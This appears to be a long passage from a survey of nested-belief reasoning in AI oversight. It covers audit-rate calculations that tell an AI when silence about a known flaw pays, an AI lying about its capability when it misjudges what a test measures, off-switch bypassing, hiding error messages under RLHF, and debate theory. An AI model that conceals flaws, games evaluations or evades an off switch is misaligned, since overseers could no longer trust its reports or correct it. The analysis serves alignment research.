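A set of alternative graphs does not capture the difference, because in both models the overseer has arguments a and b at w1 and only a at every other world. Both models therefore give the same two completions, and the AI can assign them the same probabilities in both. If it does, a method that chooses the AI's action from these graphs and probabilities must choose the same action in both models, so it is wrong in at least one of them if the best actions differ.

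### A choice that depends on her suspicion

They can differ, as a new set of invented payoffs shows. Disclosing the flaw pays the AI 0.6. Staying silent pays 1 if the flaw stays unfound and 0 otherwise. The AI thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the overseer already knows. Let r now be the chance that an overseer who doesn't know carries out an audit, which would expose the flaw. Silence is then worth

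0.7 × (1 − r),

so disclosure is better once r exceeds 1/7, or about 0.14.

Suppose an overseer audits an AI by reading its logs, which record every flaw the AI noticed and no others. An audit is therefore worth more to her if she thinks the AI knows about the flaw. Say that finding a flaw is worth 10 to her and that the burden of reading the logs depends on how busy she is. The AI can't see this burden and considers all values from 0 to 20 equally likely. She audits if the burden is below her expected gain.

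Suppose that in the three-world model she considers w2 and w3 equally likely. In the five-world model, suppose she gives probability 0.2 to each of w2 and w3, and 0.3 to each of w4 and w5. In both models she thinks there is a 50% chance of a flaw, but in the second she gives only a 20% chance to a flaw that the logs would reveal.

| What an overseer who has found nothing thinks | Expected gain from an audit | r | Value of silence | Better for the AI |
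|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI knows whether there is a flaw | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.25 | 0.525 | disclose |
| The AI may not know | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.1 | 0.63 | stay silent |

This calculation treats her suspicion as fixed, so she concludes nothing from the AI's silence. If she did draw conclusions from it, the numbers would change but the two cases would still differ. In the three-world model, if the AI always disclosed, silence would be a sign of a sound report. She would stop auditing, and the AI would again do better by staying silent. In equilibrium, an AI that has noticed the flaw stays silent 40% of the time. When it is silent, she then assigns a probability of 0.4/1.4 = 2/7 to a flaw, which makes r exactly 1/7. In the five-world model, the AI never discloses, because r is at most 0.1 even if she expects it to stay silent.

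### Why not predict her behaviour directly?

The value of silence depends on r, the probability that the overseer will act. An AI with a good estimate of how often overseers audit may therefore not need to model what they suspect.

In an old game theory dispute about this, Kadane and Larkey (1982) argued in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* for starting from a player's subjective probabilities instead of from theories of how rational players must behave. In a comment on their paper, Harsanyi (1982) objected that this meant "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational.

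The mathematics seems to favour the behavioural view. Li and colleagues consider a player with several theories about an opponent, each of which predicts her behaviour throughout the game. If the player has a probability for each theory, it can merge them into a single prediction without losing anything. Suppose the AI gives a 60% chance to an overseer who is sure it knows (r = 0.25) and a 40% chance to one who has doubts (r = 0.1). Overall, r is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.19, and silence is worth about 0.57. The AI should disclose, and it can decide this from the overall r alone.

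Storing only the value of r may not be enough when a new message arrives. In the five-world model, suppose again that w2 is the actual world and the AI is silent because r is 0.1. A colleague now tells the AI and the overseer together that the AI has checked every step and knows whether the report is sound. This public announcement deletes w4 and w5, leaving the three-world model. The overseer's probabilities for w2 and w3 rise to 0.5 each, r rises to 0.25, and the AI should now disclose. The colleague didn't say whether there is a flaw or whether the overseer has found one, and added no argument about the report. An AI that had stored only 0.1 would therefore have no basis for changing it. It also couldn't work out that r would have stayed the same if the colleague had told only the AI.

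A defender of the behavioural view can answer that the AI should store an audit rate for each possible message. Li and colleagues' merged prediction already has this form, since it specifies what the opponent does after every sequence of moves. An AI with a complete and accurate table of such responses would gain nothing from nested beliefs. The example therefore shows only that the AI needs some way to fill in the table, not that nesting is necessary in principle. With ten kinds of message, there are a million sequences of six, and the AI will have no data on most of them. A model of the overseer's beliefs can supply the missing entries from a few assumptions, but if those are wrong, many entries will be too.

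How much this matters depends on how often new situations come up. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) measured this in simulations of a trading game. *Theory of mind* is the ability to reason about the beliefs and goals of others. Three players try to reach goals on a board of coloured tiles and need chips of the right colours to move. Two of them each offer a trade to the third, who accepts the better offer or neither. An agent without theory of mind learns from experience which offers succeed. A "first-order" agent can also use the other players' positions and chips to work out what they want.

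The table shows the average number of points an agent gained by trading, after 1,000 practice games, when the rival bidder had no theory of mind.

| Setting | Learns from behaviour only | First-order theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, chips and goals every time | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| New board, chips and goals every time | 0 | 22.0 |

In the fixed setting, behaviour alone was almost enough. The zero in the second row is less informative than it looks, because the agent treated each of the about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible boards as unrelated to the others, which made its experience useless. A learner that could recognise similar boards might have done much better. An overseer who handles the same kind of report every day is in a situation more like the first row, and one who has just learned something new about the AI is in a situation more like the second.

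### When one level suffices

A single level of uncertainty is enough if the other party's actions don't depend on what it believes about the agent. Suppose the overseer audits one report in ten by lottery. Then r is 0.1 whatever she suspects, so the AI can ignore her suspicions. At that rate, it will stay silent. If she audits one in five, silence is worth only 0.56 and the AI discloses. An overseer who wants disclosure can therefore announce a high enough audit rate and keep to it, without needing to be unpredictable.

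Nesting also disappears if all information is public. When the AI and the overseer have the same information and both know this, the AI knows that the overseer knows exactly what it knows. But this removes only uncertainty about facts, and each can still be uncertain about what the other will do. Players of rock-paper-scissors can see everything about the game and its history but don't know what their opponent will choose next, so theory of mind can still help them.

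The remaining case is an AI that plans for the worst by assuming an audit is certain. It discloses and gets 0.6. With an accurate estimate of r = 0.1, it would stay silent and get 0.63, so it loses only 0.03 by being cautious.

Caution can reduce a player's payoff by much more. In an example from Li and colleagues, a player who relies on an accurate opponent model gets 1, and one who plays safe by choosing at random gets 0.5. If the opponent departs from the model in the most damaging way, the player who relied on it gets only 0.2. Relying on the model is the better choice if the probability of this is below 5/8.

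### What nesting costs

Having a prediction of its opponent's strategy can make it easier for an AI to choose a move. In the games that Li and colleagues study, the time needed to find the best reply to a predicted strategy grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree and the number of hidden types. Without a prediction, finding the best result the player can guarantee is NP-hard if the player can't randomise.

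Producing the prediction takes most of the computation, because model size and planning work can both grow steeply with each added level. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) notes that intractability results for such reasoning affect machines directly, while how people reason about similar problems remains an open question.

Nested beliefs are also hard to measure. An AI can't count how often overseers suspect it the way it can count how often they audit. Asking an overseer whether she thinks the AI has noticed a flaw may itself make her suspicious.

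It could try to infer her beliefs from her actions, but different depths of reasoning can lead to the same action. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of two players who divide a pool of items and get what they claim only if their claims are compatible. If a level-0 player claims some share, a level-1 player claims the rest. A level-2 player expects the level-1 claim and claims what it leaves over, which is the level-0 player's share, so the claim alone doesn't distinguish level 0 from level 2.

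Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed games in which each level up to about the tenth leads to a different move. The four language models they tested played accurately when told how deeply the opponent reasoned, but much less accurately when they had to infer the depth from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The models erred by using the wrong number of reasoning steps rather than by miscalculating the best reply.

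*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with asking direct questions about nested beliefs. Many questions that look deeply nested can be answered with a shortcut. For example, if the AI and the overseer openly read a log together, a question about what the AI thinks she thinks it read can be answered by reporting what the log contained. On questions that controlled for shortcuts, the average accuracy of four leading language models fell from 73.5% at the first order to 20.0% at the fourth. The human participants struggled too, so an overseer's answer to a fourth-order question would be weak evidence of what she believes.

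### What each extra level gains

In the simulations, a first-order agent reasons about what the other agent believes, and a second-order agent also reasons about what the other agent believes about it. First-order reasoning therefore has a nesting depth of two. The disclosure decision has a depth of three, so it needs second-order reasoning.

The most direct evidence comes from de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* They simulated agents playing rock-paper-scissors, two five-move variants, and a bidding game in which each player has tokens numbered one to five and uses each once. A zero-order agent predicts its opponent's next move from the opponent's past moves. They mainly compared agents one order apart.

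| Match | Advantage of the higher-order agent |
|---|---|
| First order against zero order | clear |
| Second against first | clear, but usually somewhat smaller |
| Third against second | marginal |
| Fourth against third | none, except in special circumstances |

The small gain at the third order partly reflects how these agents learn. When a second-order agent faces a third-order opponent, all of its predictions fail, so it loses confidence in them and falls back on zero-order play. Once the opponent adapts to this, the agent's second-order predictions start working again and it switches back. This switching makes the agent hard to predict. A different learning rule might give a different limit. In rock-paper-scissors, remembering the opponent's past behaviour seemed to help more than modelling its beliefs, but in the bidding game, theory of mind had benefits beyond those of memory.

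The gains don't always shrink with each added order of reasoning. In *Negotiating with other minds*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2017) studied negotiations with incomplete information. First-order reasoning helped only a little, but second-order reasoning helped a lot because it let agents think about how to communicate their interests. The case of the flawed report is more like these negotiations than like rock-paper-scissors, because the AI also has private information and its message may affect what the overseer believes.

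In the 2022 trading game, third-order reasoning still helped when the rival bidder also used theory of mind, but fourth-order reasoning added nothing. With a fixed board, two rival bidders who both used second-order reasoning gained 14.4 points each, slightly less than the 15.0 that two zero-order bidders gained. Their deeper reasoning mostly benefited the third player, who chose between their offers and gained 28.1 points instead of 21.4.

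An extra level of reasoning can also hurt a player when the opponent reasons one level higher. Li and colleagues analyse a deal from a bridge tournament in which a safe play wins with probability at least 0.6. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent and chooses a riskier play, which wins with probability 0.7 against a level-1 opponent but 0.4 against a level-3 opponent. In the actual deal, the opponent reasoned at level 3 and defeated the risky play.

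Even agents with the same goal need compatible orders of theory of mind. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents repeatedly choose between two options and score only if their choices differed. Pairs exactly one order apart got the maximum score of 75. All other pairs, including two second-order agents, averaged between 0 and 22. Two agents that reason in the same way keep making the same choice.

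How many levels an AI needs to model a human overseer depends on how deeply people reason. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) reports an estimate by Camerer and colleagues that people take about 1.5 steps of reasoning on average in experimental games. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) says that people seem to reach level 3 or 4, and perhaps higher, in tasks they find easier, but sometimes struggle with second-order reasoning when the payoffs are complex. To stay one step ahead of a typical person, an AI would therefore need only two or three levels.

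In some games, much deeper levels matter. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma repeated for a fixed number of rounds. Each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the last round the players have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. This argument reaches the first round only if the players have at least as many levels of mutual knowledge about the game's length as there are rounds. In a ten-round game, the tenth level can therefore determine whether any cooperation is possible, and players who lack it may end up better off.

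## Overseers with different or partial information

In most of the examples so far, the AI was unsure what its overseer had found but was right about what she could see and what she wanted. But an AI under evaluation can be wrong about those things. In Foxabbott and colleagues' example near the beginning, an AI mistook a test of its honesty for a test of dangerous capabilities. Their *incomplete-information multi-agent influence diagrams* (II-MAIDs) can represent such a mistake, along with what each side believes about it.

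### Two models of one test

An ordinary multi-agent influence diagram is a graph with nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent sees when it chooses. The standard theory assumes the diagram is common knowledge, so no agent can be wrong about it.

An II-MAID replaces the single diagram with a set of *subjective models*. Each model consists of a diagram and, for every agent, a probability distribution over the models in the set. One model is the true one. Since each model specifies beliefs about models that also specify beliefs, a small set can describe an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, as Harsanyi's types do. The evaluation example needs only two models.

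| Model | What the human tests | Does she see the AI's capability? | She is certain of | The AI is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (true) | honesty | yes | H | A |
| A | capability | no | A | A |

To find out what the AI thinks the human believes, we start in row H, see that the AI is certain of A, and look up the human's belief in row A. The AI thinks that she is certain of A too, and that A is common knowledge. The human knows that the AI is mistaken.

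The beliefs in an II-MAID must satisfy a *coherence condition*: in each model, an agent gives probability 1 to the set of models in which it has the same beliefs as it does in that model. Agents therefore know their own beliefs, as the introspection axioms of epistemic logic require. The condition would fail here if the AI were certain of H in model A, because in model H it would then be certain that it had a belief it didn't have.

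The example also shows why Foxabbott and colleagues don't assume a common prior. The AI gives model H probability zero in both rows, so any prior it could have updated to reach those beliefs must also give H probability zero. But H is the true model and the human is certain of it, and she couldn't have become certain by updating a prior that ruled H out.

### What the mistake costs

The AI has high capabilities with probability 0.1. Its payoff is 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if she doesn't. She deploys it if it reports "low" in model A, or if its report is true in model H.

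| The AI's policy | Value the AI expects (model A) | Value it gets (model H) |
|---|---|---|
| always report "low" | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 |
| report truthfully | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 | 1 |

The AI expects to earn 1 by always reporting "low", but it earns 0.8 on average, while telling the truth would have earned it 1. The whole loss comes from the 10% of cases where its capabilities are high, in which it expects 1 and gets −1. In the other 90%, "low" is the truth, so a tester who saw only those cases would learn nothing about the AI's honesty.

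The human doesn't need to model the AI's beliefs to choose well in this test, because she sees the capability level and the report and can deploy the AI if the two match. Its beliefs matter when she interprets the result, because an AI that lies only when it expects to get away with it may pass an honesty test if it recognises that it is being tested.

### What equilibrium leaves open

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that II-MAIDs are equivalent to *extensive-form games* (game trees) with incomplete information and no common prior. Each II-MAID can be translated into such a game and back, and matching strategies give every agent the same expected payoff according to its own beliefs. The equivalence holds at the *interim stage*, when agents already have their beliefs. Without a common prior, no distribution could describe an earlier stage.

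In a *Nash equilibrium* of an II-MAID, each agent's policy is the best one against the others' policies, according to that agent's own beliefs. An equilibrium exists if there are finitely many models, every variable has finitely many values, and no agent forgets what it has seen or done. Foxabbott and colleagues prove this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that equilibria exist.

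Some of these equilibria make little sense. The human's policy has to specify what she would do in model A as well as in model H, because the AI uses her behaviour in A to choose its report. But she is certain of H, so nothing she would do in A affects the payoff she expects, and any behaviour there is a best response. Suppose she would toss a coin to decide in A. The AI then thinks its report makes no difference, so always reporting "low" is also a best response, and the two policies form an equilibrium.

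Yet the AI also thinks that she wants to deploy weak agents and that deploying would be worth 0.4 to her on average, so it has no reason to expect her to toss a coin. The equilibrium therefore violates *common knowledge of rationality*, which requires that everyone chooses the best action given their beliefs, that everyone knows this, and so on. If she would toss a coin, reporting truthfully and always reporting "high" are also best responses for the AI, so the equilibrium concept doesn't predict what the AI will report.

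### Solving the hierarchy from the bottom

Foxabbott and colleagues' alternative is the *recursive best response*, which works for belief hierarchies of finite depth. At the bottom, a model simply fixes what everyone else will do, so the remaining agent has an ordinary decision problem. We solve it, insert the resulting policy into the models one level up in place of that agent's beliefs, and repeat until we reach the true model. In the evaluation example, this takes three steps:

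1. The AI thinks that the human expects truthful reports. In model A, her best response would be to deploy the AI if it reports "low".
2. The AI's best response to that policy is always to report "low".
3. The human predicts this. She sees the AI's actual capability, so she deploys it only if the report is true.

In this solution every agent expects the others to act sensibly given their beliefs, so the coin toss disappears. The method also assumes what Foxabbott and colleagues call open-mindedness. For any situation an agent might encounter, the agent must give positive probability to a model in which that situation can arise. Otherwise, the method wouldn't determine what the agent does in that situation.

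The procedure resembles level-k reasoning and interactive POMDPs, except that the agents can also disagree about which game they are playing. It shares their weakness that the answer depends on the guess made at the lowest level of reasoning. Suppose the AI thought that the human expected it to report the opposite of the truth. In model A she would then deploy it after a report of "high", so the AI would always report "high". In reality that report would be true only 10% of the time, and the AI would get 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Nobody would choose that guess here, but in an unfamiliar test it may be unclear what the AI thinks its testers expect.

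### An AI that knows something the overseer doesn't

In the *off-switch game* of Hadfield-Menell and co-authors (2017), the human can see everything that matters and knows at least as much as the AI. The AI can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. Both receive the same payoff, but only the human knows whether the action is good. Waiting is always safe for the AI, because she will stop the action only if it is bad.

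In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the AI each see something the other doesn't. In the main example, the human wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The AI has obtained code for this that works on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

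| Her system | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on 1.0, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. The best policy for the two together is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and wait only with modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. The AI therefore bypasses the off switch when the code is legacy, even though it wants exactly what the human wants and she is perfectly rational.

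The problem in this game is that the AI can't tell her what kind of code it has. If it could, it would always wait, she would allow the code only on the matching version, and they would get (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. A side that knows everything relevant that the other knows can also safely make all the decisions, even if neither knows the full state. So an AI can always wait if the human knows at least as much as it does, and never has to wait if it knows everything the human knows.

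Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI wait less often. An invented variant of their game shows how this can happen when the human learns more. The variant has three kinds of system and six equally likely cases.

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| old | −1 | −2 |
| new, edition 1 | 3 | −4 |
| new, edition 2 | 1 | 6 |

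Suppose first that she can tell only whether the system is old or new. The best plan is then for the AI always to wait and for her to allow the code on new systems. This plan is worth (3 − 4 + 1 + 6) / 6 = 1.

Now suppose she can also tell the editions apart. On edition 1 she wants to block modern code and allow legacy code, but she can't tell which the AI has. If the AI always waits, she has to block both, and their average payoff is at most 7/6. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking, so that a request always means modern code. She then allows the code only on edition 2, and the average is (−1 + 3 + 1 + 6) / 6 = 1.5. Her extra information raised their payoff, but it also made the AI wait less often.

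Neither more information nor more communication ever lowers the best payoff the overseer and the AI can achieve in these games. But letting them exchange a limited number of messages can also make the AI defer less. So an overseer who values the off switch for its own sake, perhaps because she doubts the AI shares her goals, can't rely on better information to preserve it.

Here the AI considers what the human may have seen and how she will respond, while she considers why it is waiting. This mutual modeling can nest without limit because the structure of the game is assumed to be common knowledge. That assumption rules out the error in the evaluation example, where the AI was wrong about what the human could see. The model also assumes that the AI loses nothing by asking and that the game has only one round.

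### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds repeated rounds and a penalty for asking. In each round, an AI with a fixed policy proposes an action. A separate control layer chooses whether to *play* the action or to *ask*, while the human chooses whether to *trust* or to *oversee*. If the control layer plays the action, it goes ahead. The human can correct the action or shut the system down only if the control layer asks and she is overseeing.

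Overman and Bayati's main theorem gives conditions under which the human can't be harmed when the AI benefits from acting more autonomously. It applies to *Markov potential games*, in which each player's value is the sum of a shared quantity and a private part that the player's own policy can't affect. If switching from asking to playing in some state makes the AI better off, the shared quantity must have risen, because the AI's private part hasn't changed. The human gains the same amount, plus any change in her own private part. Overman and Bayati assume that her private part doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing, so she can't end up worse off.

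Much of the reassurance comes from these conditions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, so that whatever helps the AI helps the human by definition. If each player's reward may differ from a shared one by up to κ per round, the human's loss can be as large as 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, this is 400κ.

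Overman and Bayati also prove that the safe policy with the least oversight is stable when the players share rewards that penalise unsafe actions and include a small penalty for asking and overseeing. Neither player can reduce the small penalty alone without risking an unsafe action. In a simulated grid, a fixed policy had learned efficient routes before lava appeared on them. The simulated overseer knew only which moves avoided immediate danger and chose one of those at random. After training, the control layer asked and the overseer intervened on about 28% of steps, and unsafe moves fell to zero. In a second test, on tasks with tools such as email and payment services, two language models learned to coordinate oversight at the risky steps. One of them played the human, so the test doesn't show how people would behave.

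Neither player models what the other knows. Both see the same state, and each learns from rewards which choice works in each state. This is enough for them to coordinate when they train together, but the game lacks the private information that made the off-switch game difficult. The contextual-bandit oversight game described at the beginning gives both players private information.

### Training an AI to look good

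An overseer also affects an AI through the ratings she gives during training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare examples of an AI's behaviour, a program learns a score that predicts their choices, and further training adjusts the AI to score higher. If the people see only part of the behaviour, their choices depend on what they think happened in the rest.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a human overseer with partial information using a belief matrix. For each record she might see, such as a log, the matrix gives the probability she assigns to each possible course of events. She compares two records by their expected value under these beliefs, and the larger the difference, the more likely she is to choose the one with the higher value. Standard RLHF leaves out the matrix and treats her choices as if she had seen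 everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each course of events always produces the same record, the AI then learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to her.

In one example, an AI installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, with invented payoffs of 6 for a success, −4 for a failure with visible errors, −5 for a failure with hidden errors, and 0 for not trying. If the log is blank, the human assigns probability h to the AI having hidden a failure and 1 − h to it never having tried.

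| The AI's policy | True value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| try, and show any errors | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 | 1 |
| try, and hide any errors | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5h = 3 − 2.5h |

Hiding errors looks better whenever h is below 0.8. If h is 0.2, hiding errors looks worth 2.5 but is worth only 0.5. In Lang and colleagues' simulation of their example, the AI switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

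More suspicion can also make the outcome worse. In their second example, the log stays blank when an installation succeeds, unless the AI turns on detailed logging, which the human would prefer not to read. If a success is worth 6 and the human thinks a blank log is equally likely to mean that the AI never tried, she values a silent success at only 3, so the AI learns to produce the long log.

Lang and colleagues call these two failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. In deceptive inflation, the AI's behaviour looks better than the best policy's, and the AI leads the human to overestimate that behaviour more. In overjustification, the AI leads the human to underestimate its behaviour less, but it behaves worse than the best policy. They prove that whenever RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, the selected policy shows at least one of these failures.

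The theorem follows from an identity. A policy's average apparent value equals its true value, plus the average amount by which the overseer overestimates it, minus the average amount by which she underestimates it. The policy that RLHF prefers looks better to her than the optimal one but is worth less, so it must lead her to overestimate more, underestimate less, or both.

In this model, the human has beliefs about what the AI did, but the AI can learn to hide errors without representing what she knows, because training favours whatever looks good to her. The result also depends on her not knowing how the AI has learned to behave. If she knew its policy exactly and reasoned ideally, she would realise that the AI was hiding a failure whenever the log was blank. Then h would be 1, and she would value hiding errors at its true value of 0.5.

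### Crediting the behaviour she thought she saw

Suppose the people who train the AI know her whole belief matrix and try to correct for her beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback then determines the value of every course of events, apart from a constant and what they call the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity consists of all the changes in values that average to zero, under her beliefs, for every record she could see. Her choices depend only on these averages, so they can't reveal such a change.

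In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages. Suppose the overseer thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the log at 6. Her feedback fits both kinds of success being worth 6, but it also fits an honest success being worth 0 and one with suppressed messages being worth 12. The second interpretation would teach the AI to suppress messages. The other example, about detailed logging, has no such ambiguity.

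In a small experiment with simulated feedback, accounting for the overseer's beliefs produced the truly optimal policy in three of four cases, while standard RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

Nobody who watches a complicated task has a probability for every possible course of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an overseer's beliefs in terms of *features*, the broad properties she cares about. Each course of events has actual feature strengths, and the overseer forms beliefs about them from a record of what happened. Her rating is the sum of the believed strengths, each multiplied by how much she likes that feature.

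They start from a real case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, and on video this looked like a grasp, so evaluators rewarded it. Suppose there are two features, "grasped the ball" and "knocked over a cup", and she rates two videos:

- In the first, she believes that the hand grasped the ball and knocked nothing over. She rates it 5.
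- In the second, she believes that it did both. She rates it 2.

If the designers know what she believed, they can infer that grasping is worth 5 to her and knocking over a cup is worth −3. If the hand in the first video was only in front of the ball, not grasping it, they should score that behaviour 0, whereas standard RLHF would score it 5.

The inference fails if she rates only the second video. The designers then know that the two features together are worth 2, but grasping could be worth −3 and knocking over a cup 5. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if no such ambiguity remains. It is complete if, for example, every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that she believes she has seen in some record. The inference can work even if she is wrong about every video, as long as her mistaken beliefs are varied enough and the designers know what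 they are.

In both models, the designers have beliefs about what the human believes the AI did, which makes two levels of nesting if the designers' own beliefs count as one. Neither model separately represents what the human thinks the AI knows. If an overseer minds a concealed flaw more than an honest mistake, the model needs a feature such as "the AI knew about the flaw", which treats the AI's knowledge as one more fact about its behaviour. This is enough to interpret the overseer's ratings, but it doesn't represent what the AI expects her to believe.

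### Where the belief model comes from

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction requires a full account of the evaluator's beliefs, which designers don't have. These beliefs differ from person to person, and even a perfectly rational evaluator would have her own expectations about how the AI behaves. Her beliefs are also difficult to learn from her ratings, because a low rating might mean that she dislikes what she thinks happened, or that she thinks something worse happened than the designers suppose. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that we can't learn both how a person makes choices and what she values without further assumptions.

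One of their answers is that the model of the overseer's beliefs doesn't have to be perfect. They prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs produces only a small error in the inferred values. The theorem doesn't help if there is ambiguity, or if the designers are badly wrong about what the overseer believes.

Lang and Forré instead let designers replace the true belief model with any complete model that *covers* it, meaning one that can represent every set of values and every pattern of ratings that the true model allows. The replacement's features don't have to be the ones the overseer has in mind. Lang and Forré prove that a model covers the true one if a linear translation turns its features into the overseer's and agrees with what she believes about each record.

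For example, the designers might not know whether she thinks about "grasped the ball" and "knocked over a cup" separately or only about an overall impression that combines them. A model with both features covers either case if her impression is a weighted sum of the two. Adding features makes the model more likely to cover hers but less likely to be complete, because her beliefs must vary enough to reveal the value of every feature.

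Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal representations of a large AI model. They are encouraged by research with *sparse autoencoders*, which translate such representations linearly into features that people can interpret. The proposal is preliminary, and they leave experiments to future work. One difficulty is that the features have to reflect what the evaluator believes about a video, including her mistakes. A capable AI model might represent the hand as in front of the ball, but the designers need to know that she thought the hand had grasped it. A model that predicted her mistakes well could also help an AI cause them deliberately.

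Designers could avoid some of this by changing what the evaluator sees. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap ratings based on partial records with a few expensive ones based on everything the AI did. They also suggest letting the evaluator question the AI about the parts she can't see. Designers might then not need to model her beliefs, but they would need to find out what the AI believes and translate it into terms she understands. Lang and colleagues describe this problem, called *eliciting latent knowledge*, as unsolved.

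## What theorems about AI debate assume the debaters know

An overseer who can't see everything an AI did could have a second AI question it, as in debate. Theorems about debate concern whether an honest debater can get the judge to reach the right answer. They specify what each party can compute and rarely mention knowledge, but what the parties can compute determines what a debater knows about the question and about the other side's mistakes.

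### Debaters who can compute anything

The first theorem, from Irving and colleagues, concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Every problem in this class has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length produces the right answer.

For the proof, suppose Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". In a debate with one statement each, Alice can win if there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge says "yes". Longer debates add alternations of "there is" and "for every". Every PSPACE problem has this alternating form for some efficient judge, so Alice can force a "yes" exactly when "yes" is correct.

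One of their examples is counting primes. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many lie in each half, and answers four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob says the count for the upper half is wrong, so she has to split that half too. After four splits, she is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check her addition and test one number. For the numbers up to 2ⁿ, n splits are enough.

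Bob needs to know much more than the judge. At every split he has to know which half contains the error, which in general means knowing the true counts. He can know them because the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The theorem therefore shares an assumption with standard epistemic logic, that agents know everything that follows from what they know.

Alice needs no model of Bob's beliefs because her winning statement works against every reply, including those of a Bob who is confused or underestimates her. The game is zero-sum, so Bob can't hurt her by departing from his best play. Beliefs about the opponent matter only to the debater with the wrong answer, who has to hope for a mistake. But this reasoning assumes that Alice can find the winning statement. Irving and colleagues note that if a model has limited capacity, a game of perfect information can behave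 like one of imperfect information.

Later work reduced how much the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that if a debate of polynomial length with an efficient judge can solve a problem, the judge can solve it by reading only about log n bits, where n is the length of the question. They use *cross-examination*, in which Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to a step that doesn't follow, and the judge checks that step. For a circuit with about a million logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and 3 more to check it. The debaters in this model are still all-powerful.

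### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) drop the assumption of unlimited computing power. They want the honest debater to do little more work than solving the problem requires, and the judge to consult people a fixed number of times, no matter how long the computation is. A human rater could then help train a contract-writing model by looking at a few sentences of each contract.

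People don't always give the same judgment twice, so one version of the protocol allows for random answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate it. Each step of the computation goes as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that the step's outcome is 1.
2. Both debaters contribute to a random number, which determines the outcome using Alice's probability. Neither of them can choose the outcome.
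3. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it and says that Alice's probability is wrong.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge samples the disputed step many times and decides who was right. If he never stops it, the outcome of the last step is the verdict. When Alice's claim is true, she has a strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3 whatever Bob does.

The number of samples depends on a constant K, which measures how much small errors in the steps can change the result, but not on the length of the computation. For K = 1, the formula in the restated protocol gives between 20 million and 30 million samples.

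Both debaters need to be able to work out each step themselves, including how people would judge it. Bob doesn't need special insight into where Alice went wrong, because he can check her steps in order. However, Alice has to write out the entire argument. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Recursive debate takes less work because Alice only has to split a claim into subclaims and defend the one that Bob challenges. But in 2020 Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate.

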